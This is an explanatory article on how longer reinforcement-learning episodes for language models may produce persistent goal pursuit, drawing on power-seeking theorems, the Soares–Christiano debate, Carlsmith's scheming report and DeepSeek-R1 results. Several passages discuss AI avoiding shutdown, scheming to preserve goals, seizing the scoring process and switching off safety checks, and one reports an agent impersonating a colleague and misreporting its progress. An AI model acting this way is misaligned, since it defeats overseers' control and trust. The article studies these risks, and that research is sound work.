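# Task horizon length in language-model reinforcement learning and persistent goal pursuit

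## What a training episode is and how its length is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it attempt tasks, grading the attempts with a scoring rule, and updating the program to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first each attempt was a single answer. Later, models wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered, and attempts now often consist of many actions on a computer and can last for hours. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether training on longer tasks produces models that plan further ahead, ration their resources, and keep pursuing a goal when something gets in the way. These traits would help an assistant do a day's work unsupervised, but they would also make a model harder to stop or correct if it were pursuing the wrong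 goal.

A language model is first trained to predict text, which it reads and writes as tokens (words or pieces of words). In this stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes this as imitation. The model copies behavior from a fixed record and gets no feedback on the results of what it writes. Given a bug report, a purely pretrained model may well continue the document with a second user complaining about the same bug.

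*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the model produces responses, each response gets a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. The loop works the same way if the rewards are random. It doesn't check whether a high score reflects good work, so the update strengthens whatever scored well.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. Researchers also call it a rollout or a trajectory. The training horizon is the length of the episodes on which a model trains. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from defining "length".

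### One bug, from report to update

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes training an openly available model on thousands of real software bugs and includes the full text of one task. The task comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user deletes one row from a ten-row dataset, but DeepChem still reports its size as ten. The user guesses that the fix is probably simple, and the reference solution adds just one line of code.

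The model receives the bug report and a copy of DeepChem's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer. On each turn it writes some reasoning and a single command. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which joins the history that the model reads before its next turn. The model can use ordinary shell commands, a few tools for searching and editing files, and a command called "submit", which ends the episode. In a sensible attempt, the model might write a short script that reproduces the wrong count and run it, search for the function that saves the altered data, open that file, add the missing line, run the script again, and submit. The training system then runs a test that the model has not seen, which deletes a row and checks that nine remain. The attempt earns 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise.

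That score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that starts after ten turns and grows to a full point at the 40-turn limit, so a successful attempt of 25 turns scores 0.5. *SWE-Master* (2026), another project that trains models to fix bugs, starts with a simpler rule that gives 1 if the submitted code passes all the specified tests and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of turns or tokens before submitting anything and so scored 0. Roughly a quarter of those had already fixed the bug, so the reward also depended on submitting in time.

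The model makes ten attempts at each problem, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The training system then updates the model by comparing each attempt's score with the average of the ten. If three pass, for example, it raises the probability of what the model wrote in those three and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other seven. If all ten score the same, none is above or below average, so the system discards them. The cycle repeats more than a hundred times with other problems. Habits that appear more often in the passing attempts than in the failing ones tend to spread, even if they had nothing to do with passing.

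Credit assignment means working out which actions in an episode caused its reward. The method here does little of this, since it reinforces every token in a passing attempt equally, including those that opened an irrelevant file and those that fixed the bug. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck for training on tasks with many actions, where attempts run from ten turns to more than a hundred.

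### Measuring the length

Two attempts at the DeepChem task, with invented round figures, illustrate different ways to measure an episode's length. A direct attempt takes 10 actions, one of which runs DeepChem's full test suite for twenty minutes. A floundering attempt takes 40 actions, many of which repeat an edit with the wrong indentation, and never runs the suite. In each turn, the model writes 300 tokens and the sandbox returns 700, adding 1,000 to the history. Apart from the test suite, a turn takes ten seconds. The comparison below leaves out the opening prompt.

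| Quantity | Direct attempt | Floundering attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the task requires | about 4 | about 4 |
| Actions the model takes | 10 | 40 |
| Tokens the model writes | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Tokens in the history at the end | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Tokens the model reads, summed over turns | 45,000 | 780,000 |
| Wall-clock time | about 22 minutes | about 7 minutes |

The direct attempt is three times as long in clock time, but a quarter as long in actions and about a seventeenth as long in tokens read. The difference in tokens is so large because the model rereads the whole history on every turn. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured real coding agents that work this way and found that runs on the same task could differ by a factor of 30 in total tokens. In the runs that used more tokens, the agents tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

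Interaction length is the number of actions a model takes in an environment that responds to them. Reasoning-token length is how much text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts. The two often rise together. *SHERLOC* (2026), which studies how models locate bugs, reports a correlation of 0.69 between turns and total tokens, with about 7,000 more tokens for each extra turn, although token totals still varied a good deal among runs with the same number of turns. But one length can rise while the other falls. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested the model Opus on code rewritten to look different but do the same thing. Opus took about 20% fewer steps than on the original code but wrote more than twice as many tokens per step. Developers can also increase the amount of reasoning directly. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*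 (2026), moving the model Kimi K3 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting multiplied the cost of fixing a bug by between 3.6 and 6.5. The largest increase was on a bug that took a median of only 15 turns.

Even "step" is ambiguous. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* points out that the mathematics allows an action to be one token or a whole reply. A 500-token answer can therefore count as an episode of 500 steps or of one, so a claim about "500-step training" means very little without a stated unit.

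Wall-clock time is probably the worst unit for measuring episode length. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, object that it combines the speed of the model, the running time of the tests and the overhead of the surrounding software. It also doesn't account for parallel work, since ten copies of a model can do far more in an hour than one. They count cumulative tokens instead. Wall-clock time is also misleading for training, because a model that waits an hour for a program to compile has a long episode but makes no decisions in that hour that it could learn from.

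Context length is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, so it is a property of the model, whereas the number of steps a task needs is a property of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes these two from each other and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. A model with a short context can still work through a very long task if the software around it summarizes progress along the way. Developers often change the number of steps and the context length together. Halfway through their training, Golubev and colleagues doubled the maximum number of turns from 40 to 80, doubled the context from about 65,000 tokens to 131,000, and switched to harder problems. Comparing the model before and after these changes therefore cannot isolate the effect of the extra turns.

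The number of actions a task requires, shown in the top row of the table, doesn't depend on how well an agent performs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish the task. By their count, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions, starting with a search and a price filter and ending at the checkout. If an agent spends 50 actions on a simple task, they consider it to be failing repeatedly at a short task.

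The realized length of an episode measures what the agent actually did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. It also describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent's only effects outside itself were the new account name and one message to the wrong person.

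The evaluation group METR also measures task length by human working time. It defines a model's task-completion time horizon as how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This describes what the model can do, and a model with a horizon of several hours may not have trained on episodes that long.

### How far back the reward reaches

The credit horizon is how far back from a reward the update reaches when it strengthens or weakens actions, and it can be shorter than the episode. In the DeepChem training it spans the whole attempt, so the test result at the end strengthens or weakens the first search command as much as the last edit. The standard way to adjust the horizon is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step between it and the action in question. At 0.9, an action forty steps before the reward gets about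 1.5% of the credit. At 1, it gets full credit, and at 0, an action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it.

The discount factor hardly mattered when language models were trained on single replies. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one prompt and one reply made up the whole episode, so there was nothing to discount. It matters a great deal when an episode contains many actions. *MONA* (2025), a training method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets the discount factor to 0. The model can still take, say, fifty actions in an episode, but the credit horizon is one action because training updates each action using only that action's own reward. That reward reflects an overseer's view of whether the action is a good idea in the longer run.

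Shortening the credit horizon alone would not produce the same effect in the DeepChem training. The only reward there arrives after "submit", so an update with a credit horizon of one action would adjust only the decision to submit. Training the earlier actions with a short credit horizon would require rewards before the end of the episode.

Suppose that writing a reproduction script on turn 2 makes a correct edit on turn 30 more likely. An update that assigns credit across the whole episode can reinforce writing the script even if no human recognized that it was useful. With a credit horizon of one action, training reinforces it only if the overseer already approves of such scripts. Arguments that long tasks teach models to prepare for distant rewards therefore usually depend on a long credit horizon as well as a long episode.

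### What "more agentic" means

"Agentic" can describe at least two things, a training set-up and the abilities a model has. Zhang, Geng and colleagues include both in their definition of agentic reinforcement learning. In the set-up they describe, a model makes a sequence of decisions in a changing environment that it sees only in part. They also say that this training gives models abilities such as planning and self-reflection. Their definition is a reasonable way to mark out a field, but it assumes that the set-up has this effect, which is the question at issue here.

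From here on, "more agentic" means more inclined to steer towards an outcome across many steps and obstacles. The term describes behavior and implies nothing about inner experience. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly describes an active agent as one that holds a goal and continues until it meets the goal or a constraint stops it. The paper also rightly separates autonomy, the share of decisions an agent takes without a person, from the length of the task. If the sandbox rejects an edit to DeepChem, one model might report the error and give up, while another rereads the file, corrects the indentation and tries again, or changes the line with a different tool. The second model is more agentic. It also shows persistence, which means continuing towards a goal after an obstacle, by a new route if necessary. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner ran for far longer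 than either model but was barely agentic, because it steered towards almost nothing.

Training on longer episodes raises three separate questions. The first is what those episodes reward. If most DeepChem attempts include at least one rejected edit, a rule that rewards only working code also rewards recovering from rejected edits. The second is what models learn from such episodes, since a reward for recovery can also strengthen blind repetition or a trick that passes the test without fixing the bug. The third is whether what they learn carries over to other tasks. A model that has learned to get around a rejected edit may have learned something about Python indentation, or it may have learned a general habit of getting around obstacles, including deliberate ones.

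## 2019 to 2023: the argument that long tasks select for goal pursuit

Years before anyone trained a language model on forty-turn tasks, AI safety researchers were debating whether machines would learn a general habit of getting around obstacles. They had almost no evidence from such training, so between 2019 and 2023 they argued from theorems, analogies and thought experiments. Many started from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as having money or staying switched on, help with almost any goal. If this is right, agents with very different goals will share some instrumental subgoals, which are things an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal.

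### Theorems about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the debate with proofs. Their proofs concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its action there determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

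A small example shows the idea behind the proofs. An operator can switch an agent off, which puts it permanently in an "off" state, or the agent can stay on and settle in any of three rooms. The agent maximizes only long-run reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders. In the other three quarters, the optimal policy stays on, even though none of the rewards is for staying on. With a thousand rooms, the off state gets the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 orders.

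Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favor an action when most ways of rearranging rewards among states favor it. They apply their result to Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state and survival leads to thousands of others. For most reward functions, a policy that maximizes long-run average reward avoids dying immediately, although few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

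They also define power as a number. The POWER of a state is the reward that an optimal policy could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

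The closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the more lasting options are worth relative to temporary ones. In a third kind of state, the agent can stay put or visit a neighboring state, but it must return immediately after each visit. When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, and this state also has a POWER of 2/3. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to about 0.58, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the neighboring state.

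When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent takes the best next state, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed, an action that opens up many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one that opens up few. When γ is 1, temporary rewards don't matter, and the theorems cover many environments in which shutdown is permanent. Between 0 and 1, keeping options open still tends to be optimal, but the proof requires one branch of the environment to contain an exact copy of the other, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The result therefore covers many more environments when the agent gives future rewards full weight, but the tendency also exists when it partly discounts them.

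This theorem describes optimal policies and does not model training on long episodes. Its discount factor sets the weight of later rewards in the total that an optimal policy maximizes over an unlimited future. By definition, such a policy exploits every route to reward, including routes that no attempt has found. Training updates, by contrast, strengthen only behavior that occurred in the network's attempts. If no attempt at the DeepChem bug tampered with the turn limit, the updates could not have reinforced tampering, however much it would have raised the score.

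Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that agents lack full information in real tasks and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Developers also choose reward functions with care, so the share of all possible functions that favor power may be a poor guide to the share among those in use. In a footnote to a later version, they add that the paper assumes a trained agent's goals resemble its reward function. They consider this roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others. Turner has since written on TurnTrout, a personal website, that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment.

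Researchers then tried to drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) requires only that a decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its reward function, redirects it to a different outcome. For example, if swapping the rewards of two states also swaps a mediocre agent's chances of ending up in them, then in the world with three rooms the agent is still more likely to end up on than off under most arrangements of the rewards. Turner thinks this version could apply to realistic agents and training.

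Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add the effect of training to the argument. They assume that an agent learns one of the many goals consistent with the rewards it receives in training. They then consider an unfamiliar situation where the agent can shut down or carry on, and prove that it will probably carry on. Training placed no constraint on the rewards of the unfamiliar states, so under most of the possible goals at least one of those states is worth more than shutting down.

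Krakovna and Kramar's result is closer to what worries people, though it still assumes a lot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it as establishing that one can construct situations in which agents very probably avoid shutdown. That is weaker than showing that real systems will meet such situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that their proof replaces the assumption that the agent is optimal with the assumption that it learns some goal consistent with its training. The same paper says it is still an open empirical question whether today's leading models internally represent shutdown as a cost.

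### Soares on surprises and stubbornness

None of these results varies the length of the training task. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, focused on length in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He observed that the AI systems of the day were bad at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering or a book series with plenty of foreshadowing. He claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their showing little behavior that looked like wanting anything.

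The argument starts from the observation that long real-world tasks keep running into unforeseen events, and no planner can prepare for all of them. Soares had earlier given the example of a biologist who tries to write down in advance what to do after every possible experimental result. There are soon too many possibilities to plan for, and a surprising result often calls for rethinking the subject, which the biologist would have to do in advance even for results that never occur. The workable plan is to have something that can reason about each result as it arrives.

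To finish long tasks reliably, whatever does the reasoning must also keep returning to the same target when obstacles get in the way. If each obstacle sent it towards a different target, it would seldom reach the original one. Soares calls this persistence wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense, but the description would start to fit one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. It already fits a chess program within chess, because the program keeps working towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

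Soares then argues that the target may not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want things that used to help with that, such as good food, warmth and the admiration of friends. They later invented birth control, which lets them pursue what they want without passing on their genes. An AI could likewise learn a mix of aims that were only correlated with success in training. It would then use its skill at removing obstacles to pursue those aims, and would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

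The argument that systems must learn to reorient is convincing, but it depends on tasks containing surprises, and length matters only because longer tasks usually contain more of them. Renaming ten thousand files takes many actions but hardly any reorientation, while a forty-move chess game takes a great deal. The claim about unintended targets has much less support, as Soares admits, and relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. The inference about shutdown also assumes that a system that learned to work around rejected edits and failing tests will treat people the same way. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the need to reorient within a task.

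### Skill without the worrying kind of want

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit, replied in the comments under Soares's post. He proposed taking a model that is very good at working out which action would maximize X and asking it about Y instead. If it finds ways to achieve Y just as readily, it has a general procedure for choosing effective actions, and anyone can redirect it by changing the prompt.

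Language models in 2023 already suggested ways around obstacles when asked how to get something done. By Soares's definition they arguably wanted things, but arguments about dangerous AI require wants that people can neither control nor discover by testing. Christiano objected that Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want".

Christiano did expect some trained systems to want things, and thought a model that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations was particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied reward during training. But Christiano expected this tendency to grow with general competence, with no special role for long tasks. In principle, the disagreement could be tested by comparing a model trained on long tasks full of surprises with an equally capable model trained on many short ones. The first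 should pursue targets more persistently if Soares is right, and the two should be about the same if Christiano is.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended Soares's view in the discussion, replied that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question to take up later. This seems to be the right reading of Soares's definition, but it concedes a lot, because Soares's warning about shutdown depends on wants that people can't control.

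Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a way to get long-term results from an AI without giving it long-term goals. In his example, an AI works on a six-month project, and a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how well it seems to serve the final objective. Training on those ratings would more plausibly teach the AI to do work that reviewers approve of than to make the outcome six months away its goal. MONA, the training method with a credit horizon of one action, relies on a similar idea. Greenblatt granted that such an AI might perform worse than one trained on the final result, but thought it was unclear how much worse.

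Greenblatt also noted that engineers had built the persistence of 2023's agents by hand, in prompts and in the software around the model, and understood how it worked. Greenblatt conceded that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead. Of all the replies, this concession matters most for what came later. Golubev and colleagues rewarded attempts to fix the DeepChem bug and thousands of others by their final result, so the reward determined which ways of persisting the model would learn.

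In a later review of Soares's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepted its central point and called it obvious. AI's inability to pursue long-term goals autonomously relieves some people, but it also disappoints investors who want AI that can run a company, and they are paying to fix it. Byrnes denied that disaster follows and named three ways to avoid it. An AI could want to finish a long project but care more about acting with integrity when the two conflict, as some people do. Developers could shape the AI's motivation so that turning on its operators never looks attractive, even in unfamiliar circumstances. Byrnes considers this sound in principle but doubts it would work in practice. Or people could keep humans in the loop and resist commercial pressure to build AI that pursues long-term goals by itself.

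Alex Turner, lead author on the 2019 theorems, expected AI to manage long tasks, including writing books with foreshadowing, without general goal-directedness across situations. Turner expected most of the AI's agency to come from software that prompted it to plan, criticize and carry out its work. Turner gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from a typical American bookstore and, if it could, an 85% chance that an AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it.

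The deadline has passed, but the predictions remain largely unresolved. *AutoFiction* (2026) describes a platform with 41 AI-written books, in which early readers found interesting descriptions and concepts but had reservations. Even if AI had clearly succeeded at writing novels, the second prediction would remain open, because the two sides never agreed on how to measure whether a model is tool-like. Turner admitted not knowing how to define the term in a way Soares would accept, and another commenter thought that defining it was almost the whole disagreement.

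### When a subgoal pays

Part of the case for selection is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on what a model wants. Suppose a coding task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.97, and one failed step ruins the attempt. A model that goes straight to work succeeds with probability 0.97ⁿ. It could instead write a test first, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise ruins the attempt. A working test catches mistakes and raises each step's success rate to 0.99, so this approach succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ.

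| Steps in the task | Success, straight to work | Success, test first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.873 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.856 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| 40 | 0.296 | 0.602 |

The test lowers the chance of success from 0.91 to 0.87 over three steps but raises it from 0.74 to 0.81 over ten. The 10% risk applies once, while the benefit of about 2% applies at every step, so the test improves the chance of success only when there are at least six steps.

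Suppose the model writes a test in half of its attempts, and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that passed. On three-step tasks, about 49% of the passing attempts include a test, so training slightly discourages tests. On forty-step tasks the share is 67%, and training quickly makes tests more common. Discounting changes how long a task must be for a test to be worthwhile. If writing the test takes one extra action and the discount factor is 0.9, the delay reduces the reward by another tenth, and the test is worthwhile only on tasks of at least 11 steps.

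The effect depends on the test's benefit recurring across steps. If the test made only one step safer, by the same two percentage points, it would not be worth the risk however long the task was. And if the model could easily undo its mistakes, as it often can when editing code, it would need the test less. Real tasks are more complicated, but lengthening a task can clearly change which subgoals training favors. By late 2025, coding agents were writing tests and notes for themselves.

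The same arithmetic applies to unwanted subgoals. Suppose a safety check wrongly blocks 2% of a model's steps, and the model can switch the check off by taking a one-time risk. On a long enough task, switching it off raises the chance of success. Training would favor switching it off if the model tries this in some attempts and the scoring rule doesn't penalize it.

This selection happens only within the task, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a model to pursue outcomes after the attempt ends, such as someone running its test next week or a safety check staying off. The model also doesn't need to represent a goal, since a habit of writing tests whenever a task looks long would earn the same reward.

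### Goals that outlast the episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how a model might come to have goals that extend past the end of the episode. Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as a way to gain power later. A model that cares only about the current episode has no motive to do this.

The answer depends on where an episode ends, which can be hard to tell. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized" episode as the period after an action during which training penalizes the model for ignoring the action's consequences. This is roughly the credit horizon, measured forward from the action instead of backward from the reward. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update responds to anything that happens after July 1. Developers may use "episode" for a different period, such as one chess game or one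 conversation.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues. Each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. A simple policy-gradient method, from the same family as the DeepChem training, learned to take the point, so its incentives ended with the day. The experimenters also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. They set it to ignore rewards on later days, but under some settings it still learned to give the points away about 90% of the time.

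Carlsmith points out that training applies direct pressure only over the incentivized episode, whether that lasts five minutes or a year. It can't reward concern for later outcomes, and a model that gives up reward during the episode for their sake will score worse. But a model could still learn a longer-term goal without direct pressure towards it. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might learn to maximize coins over the next ten minutes or over all time, and the two goals could earn the same reward throughout training.

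Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, though he says his reasons are tentative. His most concrete reason is that a model trained on month-long episodes gets practice at thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If its goals consist of many loosely connected habits, a longer-term goal could readily form from those habits. Carlsmith also has what he calls a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about the next year will more readily come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he can't say why. Researchers began to test trained models for such tendencies only in 2025 and 2026.

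The penalty for long-term goals can also fail. A model that knows it is in training and wants something far in the future may earn high reward now so that training leaves its goal intact. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that models with harmful goals would behave well for as long as they expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and that the reward for behaving well would reinforce those goals. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks. His report suggests simple precautions, including training on shorter tasks.

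Long episodes can be dangerous even if the model's goals don't extend beyond them. In a month-long episode, a model that pursues only its reward for that month would have a reason to help seize control of the scoring process if doing so increased its reward before the month ended. A five-minute episode would leave much less time for such a plan.

Short episodes can also produce long-term goals, and developers may want them to. A company doesn't have time to train a model on thousands of year-long attempts to raise its profits, but it can score an afternoon's work by how much that work seems likely to add to next year's profits. Greenblatt expected these scores to produce a model that aims to satisfy the reviewer. Carlsmith allows for that, but thinks the model might instead come to pursue next year's profits for their own sake. The reviewer might also be unable to tell a model that wants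 honest profits from one that would do serious harm to get them, since both can produce the same promising work in an afternoon. Limiting episode length would do little to prevent such a long-term goal, because the goal comes from what the reviewer rewards.

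## 2024 to early 2025: training episodes lengthen as chains of thought

In 2023, when Soares and Christiano were debating long tasks, the usual reinforcement learning episode for a language model was still a single reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes the method. The model received a customer's prompt and wrote one response, a reward model scored the response, and the episode ended. The reward model had learned from human ratings which responses people prefer. Researchers call this set-up a bandit, after the slot machine, because each round consists of one choice and one payout.

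Episodes then grew much longer because the model first wrote a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem. Each episode still ended with one answer and one score.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

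The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated the rewards. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about the training, and that observers thought it included human examples of step-by-step reasoning. A later OpenAI paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), calls programming contest problems "objectively gradable", which suggests that the rewards came from automatic checks. It also says that o1 learned to write and run code while solving a problem. Some of o1's training therefore involved actions, so its results don't isolate the effect of training on thinking alone.

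DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave a much fuller account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's most informative model is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The final R1 model also trained on worked examples, which human annotators had helped put into a conversational style, but R1-Zero had no such examples and couldn't use tools.

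R1-Zero's rewards came from simple rules. For a math problem, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided reward models because the model being trained can learn to exploit their flaws over a long run. None of the rules rewarded length or any particular way of reasoning.

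R1-Zero generated 16 responses to each question, and the update depended on how each response's score compared with the group's average, much as in the DeepChem training. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. A single score at the end made the whole response more or less likely, so the credit horizon could span tens of thousands of tokens.

Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's responses to 500 math problems before and after this training. Correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206, both about an eightfold increase.

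This growth is weak evidence about what models learn from long episodes, because the model mostly set the length itself. DeepSeek fixed only the upper limit, and episodes lengthened as R1-Zero learned to write more. At update 8,200, however, DeepSeek doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped. That suggests the old limit had constrained the model, but this was a single run, and the model was improving anyway.

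DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero had learned to check itself. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek counted ten words it considered signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and found that the model came to use them five to seven times as often as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after update 8,000.

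If responses became roughly eight times as long, that alone could account for a five- to sevenfold rise in these words, without any increase in how often they appear per page. The late surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. In the equation example, the model does go back over its work, but word counts don't measure how much of the extra text was useful checking.

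### Why responses lengthened

DeepSeek's explanation is that longer reasoning solves more problems, so rewarding correct answers produces longer reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that part of the growth came from a detail of the update formula. R1-Zero's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first gives each response an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

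The usual version of GRPO then averages over the tokens in each response, so each token's update is weighted by A divided by the response's length. Lambert notes that this seems sensible if only the outcome matters, because averaging makes every response count equally.

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. Each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Dividing the advantage by the response's length gives each token −0.00058 in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 in one of 10,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favors shorter ones. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, the net effect can be to make responses longer even if the extra text doesn't help.

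To test this, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under both methods, responses lengthened while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept lengthening only under ordinary GRPO. The corrected method also produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems without losing accuracy. GRPO's formula explains some of the growth, particularly in failed attempts, but the early growth under the corrected method suggests that longer reasoning also helped the model earn reward.

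It is unclear how much the formula affected R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and doesn't show the division by length. R1-Zero's correct answers also became eight times as long, although the division should favor short correct answers. But a model has no advance signal of whether its answer will be wrong, so a tendency to write at length could spread from its wrong answers to its correct ones.

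Later experiments confirmed that the update formula affects response length, but they complicated the explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer responses when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with GRPO and a related method, GSPO, changing only the update formula. Responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. They think this is because GSPO discards more of the tokens from wrong answers, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. They consider the bias in GRPO fairly minor because the effects of correct and incorrect answers on length roughly balance.

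They also found that with GSPO, responses shrank when the model trained on one set of problems with images, but grew when the researchers added math problems that required more complex reasoning. Other work also shows that responses don't always grow. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the trained models' responses averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on a standard set of math problems, close to the original model's 466. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO on questions about sound recordings reduced response length almost to zero, because the model could earn the reward with very short answers.

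*Residual Advantage* (2026) reports one run in which correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones mostly fluctuated between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the token limit. The reward in that run penalized length only in correct answers.

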